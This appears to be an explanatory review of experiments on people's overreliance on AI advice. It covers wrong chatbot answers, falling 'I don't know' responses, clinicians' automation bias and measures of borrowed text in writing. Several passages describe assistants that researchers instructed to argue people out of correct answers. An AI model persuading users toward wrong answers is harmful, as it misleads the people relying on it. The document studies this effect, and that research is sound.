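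The chatbot made people more confident. In Study 1, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. Some of the increase was justified, because they also got more answers right, about 51 percent compared with 46 percent, counting questions with right and wrong advice together. If the ratings are read as percentages, people were overconfident by about 26 points with the chatbot and 20 without it. In Study 3, people rated their confidence in each answer separately, and their ratings did not differ significantly between questions with right and wrong advice.

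In Studies 1 and 2, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. In Study 1, a participant one standard deviation above average in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following it. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so following the chatbot may have raised their trust in it. People who scored higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, followed wrong advice less in Study 1 but not in Study 2. When Shaw and Nave combined all three studies, higher scorers were less likely to surrender.

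### How many people the wrong advice misled

Participants followed the wrong advice on 80 percent of the questions for which they chose to consult the chatbot, which doesn't mean that a chatbot can mislead 80 percent of people. They opened the chat for 53 percent of the questions with wrong advice, so they consulted the chatbot and accepted its wrong answer on about 42 percent of all questions with wrong advice.

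The 80 percent also includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people without AI got more than half the questions wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all questions, including those where people didn't open the chat. If an unopened chat had no effect, we can divide 14.3 by 0.528, the share of questions on which people opened the chat, to get a loss of about 27 points when they did open it. So of every 100 times someone opened the chat and got wrong advice, about 80 ended with the chatbot's answer, but only about 27 of those would otherwise have ended with the right one.

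That loss is still serious. By the same method, right advice raised accuracy among people who opened the chat by about 46 points, to roughly 93 percent. They would therefore have got about 46 percent right alone, and wrong advice took away nearly three in five of those right answers.

People hold on to their answers more when they are sure of them. At the end of the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the assistant argued against the correct answer that each person was surest of. Participants were 95 percent confident on average, but they gave in 42 percent of the time after a conversation and 17 percent after a one-line message stating the wrong answer. How often people follow the AI also varies between tasks. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which tested AI advice based on several kinds of data, people corrected wrong advice in about 40 percent of cases, twice the override rate in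 Shaw and Nave's first study.

"Cognitive surrender" is also a stronger description than the data support. Shaw and Nave counted a case as surrender if a person consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answer, and as offloading if the person overrode the wrong answer and was right. Across the three studies, 73.2 percent of the cases in which people consulted a chatbot that was wrong were surrender and 19.7 percent were offloading. In the remaining 7.1 percent, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one. They did not measure scrutiny directly, so someone who read the explanation twice and found it convincing would count as having surrendered. Someone who accepted a right answer without thinking would not appear in these percentages. Participants also had to type in their answers, so most of those who followed the chatbot must have read at least its conclusion.

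Deference to the chatbot also produced the 25-point gain from right advice, although Wharton Executive Education (2026), in a summary of the research, concludes that "the danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI." The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it got more questions right overall than people who did not. Based on the figures from Study 1, it would lower the average score only if it were wrong on more than about 64 percent of questions, assuming people kept using it in the same way. Skitka's monitoring aid likewise caused errors of its own but improved performance overall.

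### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

People who don't know an answer can also decline to give one. Shaw and Nave did not measure this, so Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform or the animal on the bow of a pirate ship. They could always leave an answer blank or say they didn't know.

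Some participants could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen details that rarely appear in online text so that the model would usually get them wrong. In Study 1a the model answered live. In later studies, participants saw one of three replies it had given earlier. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". In Study 4 the AI's reply appeared automatically.

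| Study | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
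| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know", whether they had to request its reply or saw it automatically. Money made them more careful with the AI. In Study 3, for example, they requested its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Their accuracy rose by 5 to 7 points, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on "I don't know" answers, but found no significant evidence of this in any of the three studies.

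Only Study 2 measured confidence. When no money was at stake, people without AI averaged 30 out of 100 and people with AI averaged 76. With money at stake, the averages were 38 and 74. The people who said they didn't know can't account for much of this gap. Even if all of them had reported zero confidence, the others in the group with no AI and no money at stake would have averaged only about 36.

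The fall in accuracy is less surprising, because advice that is nearly always wrong must lower the scores of people who follow it, unless they would have been wrong anyway. Not all the prepared replies were wrong. One correctly described the turtle in an animated film as green, and another said the football kit was white with blue trim, when the list of acceptable answers included "white". Someone who copied a random reply every time would therefore have scored up to 11 percent. Participants with AI and no money at stake did about the same, scoring between 7 and 11 percent.

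A more informative comparison is with people who had no AI, who got about 27 percent right when no money was at stake. People with AI therefore lost around two-thirds of the right answers they would probably have given without it. According to research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, people usually move only about a third of the way toward another person's advice, so this is an unusual amount of deference. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants used other sources, so some of the right answers may have come from web searches. If so, people with AI may have searched less because they already had an answer.

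Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants who followed the AI could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was usually wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions on which the model failed, so anyone used to reliable chatbots had a reason to follow this one.

The same problem affects Marcoccia and colleagues' preferred explanation, that AI lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. Participants won 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile whenever they were more than 50 percent sure. Those with AI reported 74 percent confidence on average, which made answering a reasonable choice even though their confidence was misplaced. Those without AI averaged only 38 percent and still answered about four questions in five. The rise in confidence could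 therefore explain the fall in "I don't know" answers even if the threshold stayed the same.

### Whether the error rate matters

Both studies used AI that was wrong far more often than current models are on ordinary questions. Shaw and Nave designed their chatbot to be wrong about half the time. The film questions suited an error-prone model. Marcoccia and colleagues found that several stronger models often answered them correctly, although all of these models failed to identify one character's car.

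A high error rate increases the total damage, but it does not necessarily explain why people followed the advice. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave people no feedback and varied whether the assistant was right in all, half or none of four conversations. The assistant then argued against their answer to a fifth question, usually one they were unsure about. People adopted its answer 90 percent of the time when it had been right in all four conversations, 88 percent when it had been right in half and 89 percent when it had been right in none. In a short experiment without feedback, people seem to act on how accurate they expect AI to be, so planting fewer errors would probably not have changed their behaviour much.

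The assistants in that experiment had instructions to persuade, unlike an ordinary chatbot. Participants could tell right advice from wrong to some extent when they had knowledge of their own to compare it with, but not on the questions they were least sure about. In the first conversation, about an answer they felt sure of, an assistant that disagreed with them persuaded them 88 percent of the time when it was right and 54 percent of the time when it was wrong.

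If people used a more accurate chatbot in the same way, its rare mistakes would do much less total harm. Based on figures from Shaw and Nave's first study, people using a chatbot that was wrong 5 percent of the time would score about 69 percent on average, compared with 71 percent for one that was never wrong and 46 percent for no chatbot at all. But people would be no better at catching each mistake. How many they caught would also depend on the kind of mistake. Shaw and Nave planted errors that people find tempting, and Marcoccia and colleagues asked about details that few people remember. An obvious mistake in a subject the user knows well should mislead fewer people than the errors in either experiment did.

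## Experiments with doctors and other clinicians

Doctors can check an AI's diagnosis against years of training, so they ought to be harder to mislead than people answering questions about films.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested whether 27 radiologists would weigh AI suggestions or simply accept them. The radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast finding is, and gave each their own rating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers the result the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias among clinicians.

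Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent, and very experienced ones from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced group may have followed as many as 80 percent of the wrong suggestions, about the same as their rate for right ones. The very experienced group followed at most 54.5 percent of the wrong suggestions, so they followed right suggestions more often than wrong ones by at least about 28 percentage points.

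The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the inexperienced group's 79.7 percent does not measure how well they would have scored alone. The 60-point fall combines their gain from right suggestions and their loss from wrong ones.

Experiments that measure unaided performance can separate weighing AI suggestions from accepting them unread. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes a radiography experiment in which participants answered before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. These losses are much smaller than Dratsch's figures might suggest, but people may be more reluctant to change an answer they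 have already committed to.

Specialists can also make omission errors, missing what an AI system fails to flag. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without it and 39 percent with it.

### Training in AI and training in the specialty

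Doctors might be harder to mislead because they know how AI goes wrong or because they know medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional medical references and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors had access to unaltered recommendations, and the other half to a set with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

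Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. That figure averages all six cases, so if the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The doctors could have checked the recommendations against other references, which makes this better evidence of overreliance than an experiment that forbids people to look anything up. Because every doctor had taken the course, Sánchez points out, the trial shows that the training did not prevent the harm, but it does not show that the training was useless.

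Training in radiology seemed to make a large difference in a simulation by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty residents, who are doctors training in radiology, read 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Half the estimates across the experiment were deliberately wrong. Ten residents were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast radiology.

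The junior residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a routine follow-up, in 77.3 percent of cases when the AI's estimate was correct and 45.3 percent when it was wrong. In the cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92 to 48 percent. The senior residents' accuracy barely changed, at 90.7 percent with correct estimates and 89.3 percent with wrong ones. They also recognised the errors, rating their confidence in the AI's estimates at a median of 5 out of 5 when the estimates were correct and 1 when they were wrong. The juniors' median ratings were 4 and 3.

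The senior residents resisted wrong advice better than Dratsch's very experienced radiologists did, probably in part because the residents read written descriptions of the findings instead of images. Someone who knew the rules could work out the answer from the text, and the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. A mammogram leaves more room for doubt about what is there. Expertise makes checking quicker and more likely to catch an error, but only if the case contains enough information for the expert to answer independently. The senior residents also seem to have gained almost nothing from right estimates, so they may have resisted the AI mainly because they did not need it.

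The experiment was small, and the residents completed it online without supervision, so some may have looked things up. It also had no comparison group working without AI. If right and wrong estimates influenced the juniors equally, they would have scored about 61 percent without AI, and wrong estimates would have lowered their scores by 16 points instead of 32.

Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, ran a simulation in which 223 doctors and nurses made 1,338 decisions about maceration, the softening of skin by moisture, from photographs of wounds. An AI system, not a chatbot, gave recommendations about the images. Whether the recommendation was right affected accuracy more than factors such as the clinician's experience did.

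*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that wrong recommendations made clinicians significantly less accurate than they were unaided. It also reports that right recommendations made an accurate decision ten times as probable. This presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10 percent cannot rise tenfold. For a clinician with an even chance of being right, a tenfold increase in the odds would raise that chance to about 91 percent.

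Even where expertise protects clinicians, using AI may weaken that expertise. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can become cancer, 28.4 percent of the time before their centres introduced AI and 22.4 percent afterward. The study covered three months on each side and had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall.

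### Mistakes doctors would have made anyway

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors from Madrid's health service held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 difficult cases. An assistant that used GPT-4o listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses and further questions, but the doctor could see its suggestions only in consultations chosen at random. The researchers hid the suggestions in the rest to estimate how often doctors would have made the assistant's mistakes anyway.

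Cusacovich and colleagues did not plant errors in the assistant's suggestions. Its leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where doctors could see it and in 47 of the 120 where they could not. In these cases, doctors put the assistant's wrong diagnosis first 57 percent of the time when they could see it and 40 percent of the time when it was hidden. Much of the agreement with wrong advice would therefore probably have happened without the assistant. After adjustment, showing the suggestion increased this agreement by 17 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a decrease of 3 points to an increase of 37. The researchers treat this as only a possible sign of overreliance.

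Their counts also make it possible to compare the effects of right and wrong suggestions, assuming that the assistant was right in all the remaining consultations:

| How often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions visible | 73 of 89 (82%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Suggestions hidden | 47 of 73 (64%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Difference | 18 points | 16 points |

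Seeing a suggestion increased agreement with it by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Doctors who could see the suggestions agreed with right ones 25 points more often than with wrong ones, and the gap was 24 points when the suggestions were hidden. On these figures, the doctors knew enough medicine to agree with right diagnoses more often than wrong ones, but showed little sign that they could tell when a suggestion should change their minds. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate ability to do so.

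The assistant still helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the correct one in 75 percent of consultations with visible suggestions and 65 percent without. Consultations took about 11 percent longer with suggestions, so the doctors did not simply use the assistant to finish sooner.

Cusacovich and colleagues found the largest gain, 44 points, in the hardest quarter of cases, and a loss of 8 points in the easiest quarter. The loss might mean that the assistant led doctors to abandon correct diagnoses, but it could also come from how the cases were sorted. A case counted as easy if doctors who couldn't see the suggestions had usually diagnosed it correctly, and each case had only about three such consultations. Some cases will have looked easy because those few doctors were lucky, so assisted doctors would seem to do worse on them even if the assistant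 had no effect. The same problem exaggerates the gain on hard cases.

Doctors can also underuse AI. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases with conventional references, and half also had GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors with GPT-4 must have failed to get or accept many answers that would have raised their scores. Goh and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

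Doctors also defer to wrong advice from humans. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### A trial in working clinics

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) challenges these experiments most directly. It reports a randomized trial with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist. PreA asked about their symptoms and wrote a report with their medical history, possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatment. The specialists read the report on the patient's phone for an average of 15 seconds. For the other patients, the specialists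 received only the patient's age and sex.

Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who had not. To see whether specialists were adopting PreA's conclusions, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell notes specialists wrote with PreA's help from notes they wrote without it. The classifier did no better than chance, with an F1 score of 0.57 (P = 0.81). Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content".

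F1 combines the share of notes labelled "assisted" that really were assisted with the share of assisted notes that the classifier found. The sample contained 576 assisted notes and 300 unassisted ones, so labelling each note by coin toss would also give an F1 of about 0.57. The classifier evidently found no consistent difference between the two groups of notes, but specialists could have deferred to PreA without creating such a difference.

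Suppose one specialist is inclined to diagnose gastritis but switches to reflux after reading it in PreA's report, and a colleague makes the opposite switch for another patient. Both have deferred to PreA, but their notes still contain one case of gastritis and one of reflux. The classifier's input included the notes but not PreA's reports, so it could not check whether each diagnosis had moved toward the one PreA suggested. Separate tests of diagnoses, test orders and treatments compared only how many of each the specialists recorded, and that number stays the same when one diagnosis replaces another.

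The test could also easily have missed occasional deference that did leave a trace. Suppose PreA changed one assisted note in ten so distinctively that the classifier always recognised it, while the other notes gave no clue. F1 would rise from about 0.57 to 0.61. Tao and colleagues kept about 290 notes, a third of the total, for testing, and guessing by coin toss would score at least 0.61 on a set that size about one time in ten. A real classifier would recognise such changes less reliably. The trial did not check how much deference the classifier could detect, for example by testing it on notes in which researchers had replaced the specialists' diagnoses with PreA's.

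Tao and colleagues showed the report on the patient's phone so that specialists could not copy it into their notes. The lack of copied wording is therefore weak evidence of what specialists would do if the report appeared in the same window as the note, with a button to insert it.

A later comparison of the reports with the notes is more informative, but ambiguous. PreA's diagnoses substantially agreed with the specialist's in 66.7 percent of cases. In most of the rest, the notes contained no diagnosis to compare, and the two clearly disagreed in no more than 5.7 percent of cases. Specialists may have followed PreA, or both may have recognised the same common illnesses. Agreement was also defined generously, to include diagnoses that appeared among PreA's accepted alternatives. Patients in the unassisted group never used PreA, so the comparison cannot show how often specialists would have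 agreed with its diagnoses without seeing them.

The specialists seem to have used the reports. Of the 111 specialists, 72 rated PreA useful or very useful for decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses as a valued feature. They may have treated these diagnoses as confirming their own views, or as a reason to stop asking questions. To find out, researchers would need to have PreA interview every patient, withhold some of the reports at random, and ask independent experts to identify PreA's mistakes. They could then see whether specialists made the same mistakes more often when they had read the report.

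### Why the clinic may differ from the laboratory

The laboratory studies exposed clinicians to frequent AI errors, with wrong suggestions in 30 percent of Dratsch's main set and half of the breast-imaging evaluations. A more accurate system would create fewer opportunities for harm. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. The trial is strong evidence that the AI-supported programme worked, but radiologists could still have missed some cancers because the AI did not flag them, even though they found more overall.

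Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns clinicians of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. An evaluation that Sánchez cites found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so it is hard for them to work out a system's error rate.

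The risk of injuring a patient should make clinicians check AI suggestions more, but a specialist with about four minutes for each patient has less time to check than most people in an experiment. Clinicians in practice can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and they may discover an early mistake when the results come back. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that measures such as reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. A specialist might ignore PreA's diagnosis but save time because PreA has already recorded the patient's medical history.

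Clinicians who know that researchers will score their answers may take more care, or they may trust the tool more because they assume the researchers would not give them a faulty one. Kücking's *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* reports that participants in an earlier wound-image experiment knew they would receive recommendations but not that some could be wrong. Being observed could also have changed behaviour in the PreA trial, because the specialists knew they were testing a new tool and had to rate its reports.

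Clinicians sometimes accept wrong computer output in ordinary care, even when it could harm patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent blood clots.

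## Comparing what people write with what the AI suggested

Researchers who study open-ended writing often measure how closely the finished text resembles the AI's suggestion, because a task like writing an essay about friendship has no single correct answer. When there is a correct answer, such as whether an electrocardiogram shows atrial fibrillation, researchers can count the clinicians who accept a false reading. Resemblance measures how much of the suggestion writers adopted, but not whether adopting it did any harm.

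### Four kinds of similarity

The simplest measure is word overlap, or Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = distinct words found in both texts ÷ distinct words found in either text

Suppose the assistant writes "Attendance rose because of the new timetable" and Carla changes this to "Attendance rose after the timetable changed". The two sentences share four of their nine distinct words, so their similarity is 4/9, or 0.44. If she had written "Attendance fell because of the new timetable", the similarity would be 6/8, or 0.75. The sentence that contradicts the suggestion scores higher than the paraphrase because the measure doesn't account for meaning.

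Welzel and Vincent add three other measures. For structural similarity, software reduces each word to its dictionary form and labels it as a noun, verb and so on. It then turns each text into a list of numbers based on these labelled words and compares the lists:

cosine similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

A and B are the two lists, A · B is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |A| and |B| are their lengths as vectors. Texts that use the same labelled words in the same proportions score 1, and texts with none in common score 0. Despite its name, this measure depends heavily on vocabulary, so two essays that made the same points in the same order but in different words would score low.

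The same formula can measure similarity of meaning when applied to sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a language model trained to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. "Enrolment grew when class hours changed" shares no words with the assistant's sentence about attendance, but its embedding should be fairly close. Finally, a writer may pick up a suggestion's optimism without using any of its phrases. To compare sentiment, software labels the sentences in both texts as positive, negative or neutral and checks how well the labels match.

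### Why researchers need people who never saw the suggestion

People who write about the same subject use many of the same words, with or without AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) supervised 211 undergraduates, some of whom could use AI, as they studied an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and wrote an essay about it. Essays by students without AI had an average cosine similarity of 0.788 to one another, and access to AI changed this figure by only 0.003. A researcher who saw only the essays written with AI might have attributed their similarity to the chatbot, when it came from the assignment.

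Software for detecting AI text also flagged 6.6 percent of the text by students without AI. Some of these students may have used AI against the rules, and others may write in a way that resembles AI. Access to AI raised the flagged share by 22 percentage points but did not make the essays more alike. Each student had a separate conversation with the chatbot, so the text they borrowed could differ from one student to the next.

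To isolate the effect of a suggestion, researchers can compare it with texts by people who saw it and by people who did not:

effect of the suggestion = average similarity among people who saw it − average similarity among people who did not

This comparison gives an average for a group. If Carla's report scores 0.13 and reports written without the suggestion average 0.10, we can't tell from the difference which of her words she borrowed.

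The comparison group must also have no indirect contact with the AI's ideas. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) describes an experiment in which people read earlier participants' ideas before adding their own. People in the control group saw only ideas from others in that group, so they could not pick up AI ideas second-hand.

### An experiment with a short story

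Welzel and Vincent recruited 47 people online and had them read "After Twenty Years", an O. Henry story about a wanted man who returns to meet an old friend, now a policeman. Each person completed two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. In the analytical task, participants judged whether the wanted man, Bob, had been wise to keep the appointment. The AI suggestion for this task was a complete one-paragraph answer. In the creative task, they rewrote the final scene from the policeman's point of view, and the AI suggestion was a five-point outline with a recommended focus.

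Welzel and Vincent compared every response with the suggestion for its task, whether or not the writer had seen it. The table shows the average similarity for responses written without the suggestion, then for those written with it.

| Measure | Both tasks | Analytical task (complete answer) | Creative task (outline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.093 → 0.108 | 0.104 → 0.128 | 0.082 → 0.087 |
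| Structure | 0.025 → 0.042 | 0.035 → 0.061 | 0.015 → 0.021 |
| Meaning | 0.642 → 0.676 | 0.670 → 0.707 | 0.615 → 0.643 |
| Sentiment | 0.040 → 0.092 | 0.070 → 0.147 | 0.011 → 0.036 |

Text by people who saw the AI's suggestion scored 0.676 for similarity in meaning to it, compared with 0.642 for people who had never seen it. The difference could be due to chance, so the higher score is not good evidence of heavy borrowing.

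The increase in word overlap was small. For a response and a suggestion of 100 distinct words each, it would mean two or three more shared words, or about four more on the analytical task. Nobody seems to have pasted in the complete answer unchanged, since even one person doing so among the 24 who saw it would have raised the group's average by about 0.037, more than the actual difference of 0.024.

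However, Welzel and Vincent had excluded seven of their original 54 participants for using outside AI tools, after examining people who pasted text into their responses. The exclusions made sense because the researchers needed to know which suggestion each person had seen, but they may also have removed the people most inclined to accept AI text unread.

Welzel and Vincent describe the 12 comparisons in the table as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. A Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment that divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, would require a p-value below about 0.004. Word overlap (0.003) and sentiment (0.002) on the analytical task would pass. Sentiment for both tasks together is borderline, and overall word overlap (0.050) would fail. The best-supported finding is therefore that the complete answer influenced people's wording and tone.

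Although the outline had smaller measured effects, 22 of the 23 people who saw it said they had used it, compared with 15 of the 24 who saw the complete answer. Of these 37 people, 22 said the suggestion gave them direction and 10 mentioned its wording. Comparing words can miss most of an outline's influence, even when its sequence of events shapes a whole scene.

The outline also had little text to copy. It contains fewer than 50 distinct words, so a scene with 150 distinct words would have a word overlap below 0.33 even if it used every word in the outline. Welzel and Vincent acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of the task, because everyone who saw an outline was doing the creative task.

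People did not seem to use the suggestions to finish sooner. They averaged 18.2 minutes with the complete answer and 15.2 without it, and 20.9 minutes with the outline and 16.3 without it. Both differences could be due to chance.

Welzel and Vincent do not call any of this borrowing overreliance, because they did not measure whether it made the responses worse. They are right to avoid the term, since a similarity score would not distinguish Ben from Ana. It would have helped to have the responses graded independently and to check whether participants cited the same details from the story that appeared in the suggestion.

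They also built a writing editor with bars that show, as the user types, how similar the draft is to AI text the user has saved. Four university students tried it while thinking aloud. One noticed a bar jump after pasting something in, and another tried to push the bars down. A third concluded from the display that they could rely on the AI more.

The display evidently drew attention to borrowing, but four people are too few to establish an effect on anyone's writing. A user can also lower the bars by swapping words for synonyms, without checking any claims. Welzel and Vincent warn against treating low similarity as the definition of good writing.

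### Impossible uses for a paperclip

Researchers can plant errors even in a task with many acceptable answers. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. The chatbot used summaries of earlier conversations for some participants, survey answers for others, and no personal information for a control group.

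On the last day, participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip. They could open a window with 20 AI suggestions. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposedly impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. An AI model then counted how many suggestions of each kind appeared in each person's list. It matched them by meaning, so it also counted reworded suggestions. It miscounted in two of 1,000 test cases.

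Personalisation had no clear effect on how many impossible uses people submitted. Compared with the control group, the average was 0.12 higher with the chatbot that remembered conversations and 0.17 higher with the one that used the survey. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and their margins of error make an increase of even one suggestion unlikely. People whose chatbot remembered conversations also submitted 0.48 more suggestions that were plausible, but that analysis was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests. These differences between groups do not show how many impossible uses a typical person accepted.

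Akbulut and colleagues define overreliance in this task as the number of impossible suggestions submitted, but the payment rules gave people a reason to submit them. Participants expected 10 cents for each plausible use, up to 20 uses, and another $2 if all 20 were plausible. To earn the $2, they would have to replace the ten bad suggestions with good uses of their own. Someone unwilling to do that could expect $1 either by carefully picking out the ten good suggestions or, with less effort, by copying all 20 unread.

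The experiment also had no group without suggestions, and people might think of some uses on the impossible list unaided, such as picking a deadbolt lock. Another use on the list, replacing a compass needle, is possible with a magnetised steel paperclip, so a participant who knew this and wrote it down would count as overreliant.

### Text that passes between a writer and a chatbot

When people chat separately with a chatbot, they each see different suggestions, so researchers need a record of each conversation. Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues kept these records in a laboratory experiment at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, reported in *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks* (2026). They asked 360 people, mostly students, to write about 150 words on what they would create if they could do so by thought alone. Of these, 212 could use ChatGPT. Other people rated the texts for creativity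 out of 10, without knowing which writers had access to AI.

Atzori and colleagues compared each person's text with everything the chatbot had written for them, using a cosine similarity that gives more weight to distinctive words. The average similarity was 0.44 when participants competed for payment, 0.38 when each rating point earned money, and 0.46 when payment depended on a lottery.

These averages include people who never used the chatbot, about 23 percent of those with access. If these people were counted as zero, the average among users was about 0.56, with little difference between the payment schemes. The average under payment by rating seems to be lower because fewer people used the chatbot, not because users borrowed less from it.

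After statistical adjustment, people who asked the chatbot for an idea showed more overlap, with similarity scores about 0.30 higher than those of people who did not ask. Part of this gap may reflect a difference between people who used the chatbot and people who didn't, since those who never opened the chat could not have asked for an idea.

Texts with more overlap also received higher creativity ratings, with a 0.3 increase in similarity score corresponding to about a quarter of a point. Borrowing may have improved the texts, but participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who borrowed more may have differed in other ways.

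Ratings rose with the number of queries up to about eight and then fell. Atzori and colleagues consider this inconsistent with simple copying and pasting, and suggest that participants were exploring and revising ideas. Sending several queries suggests more involvement than sending one, but a participant could still have used the final reply without reading it.

The similarity scores in this experiment have no baseline. The 148 people without ChatGPT wrote on the same subject, so comparing their texts with the replies ChatGPT gave to others would have shown how much overlap occurs without borrowing. It is also unclear who borrowed from whom. A person who pastes in a finished draft and asks for corrections will get most of it back, and the measure will count the person's own words as overlap with the AI.

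Logs of accepted text largely avoid these problems. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) recorded 149 people in India and the United States as they wrote short texts, such as a description of a favourite food. The software offered up to ten words at a time in grey, which writers could accept with the Tab key.

Among participants given no special information about the AI, suggestions supplied 36 percent of the characters in the final texts, although people accepted only about 9 percent of the suggestions they saw. The software requested a new suggestion every half-second, and writers could dismiss one by continuing to type, so the low acceptance rate does not necessarily show that they chose carefully. Gao and colleagues call the acceptance rate a coarse measure, partly because people can later change or delete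 what they accept.

### Borrowed ideas and careful reading

Even a complete record of typing and pasting can misrepresent who did the thinking. Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *NIRVANA*, recorded every keystroke and paste as 77 students wrote an essay about automation with ChatGPT available. They calculated two ratios:

human contribution ratio = words in the final essay that the student typed ÷ all words in the final essay

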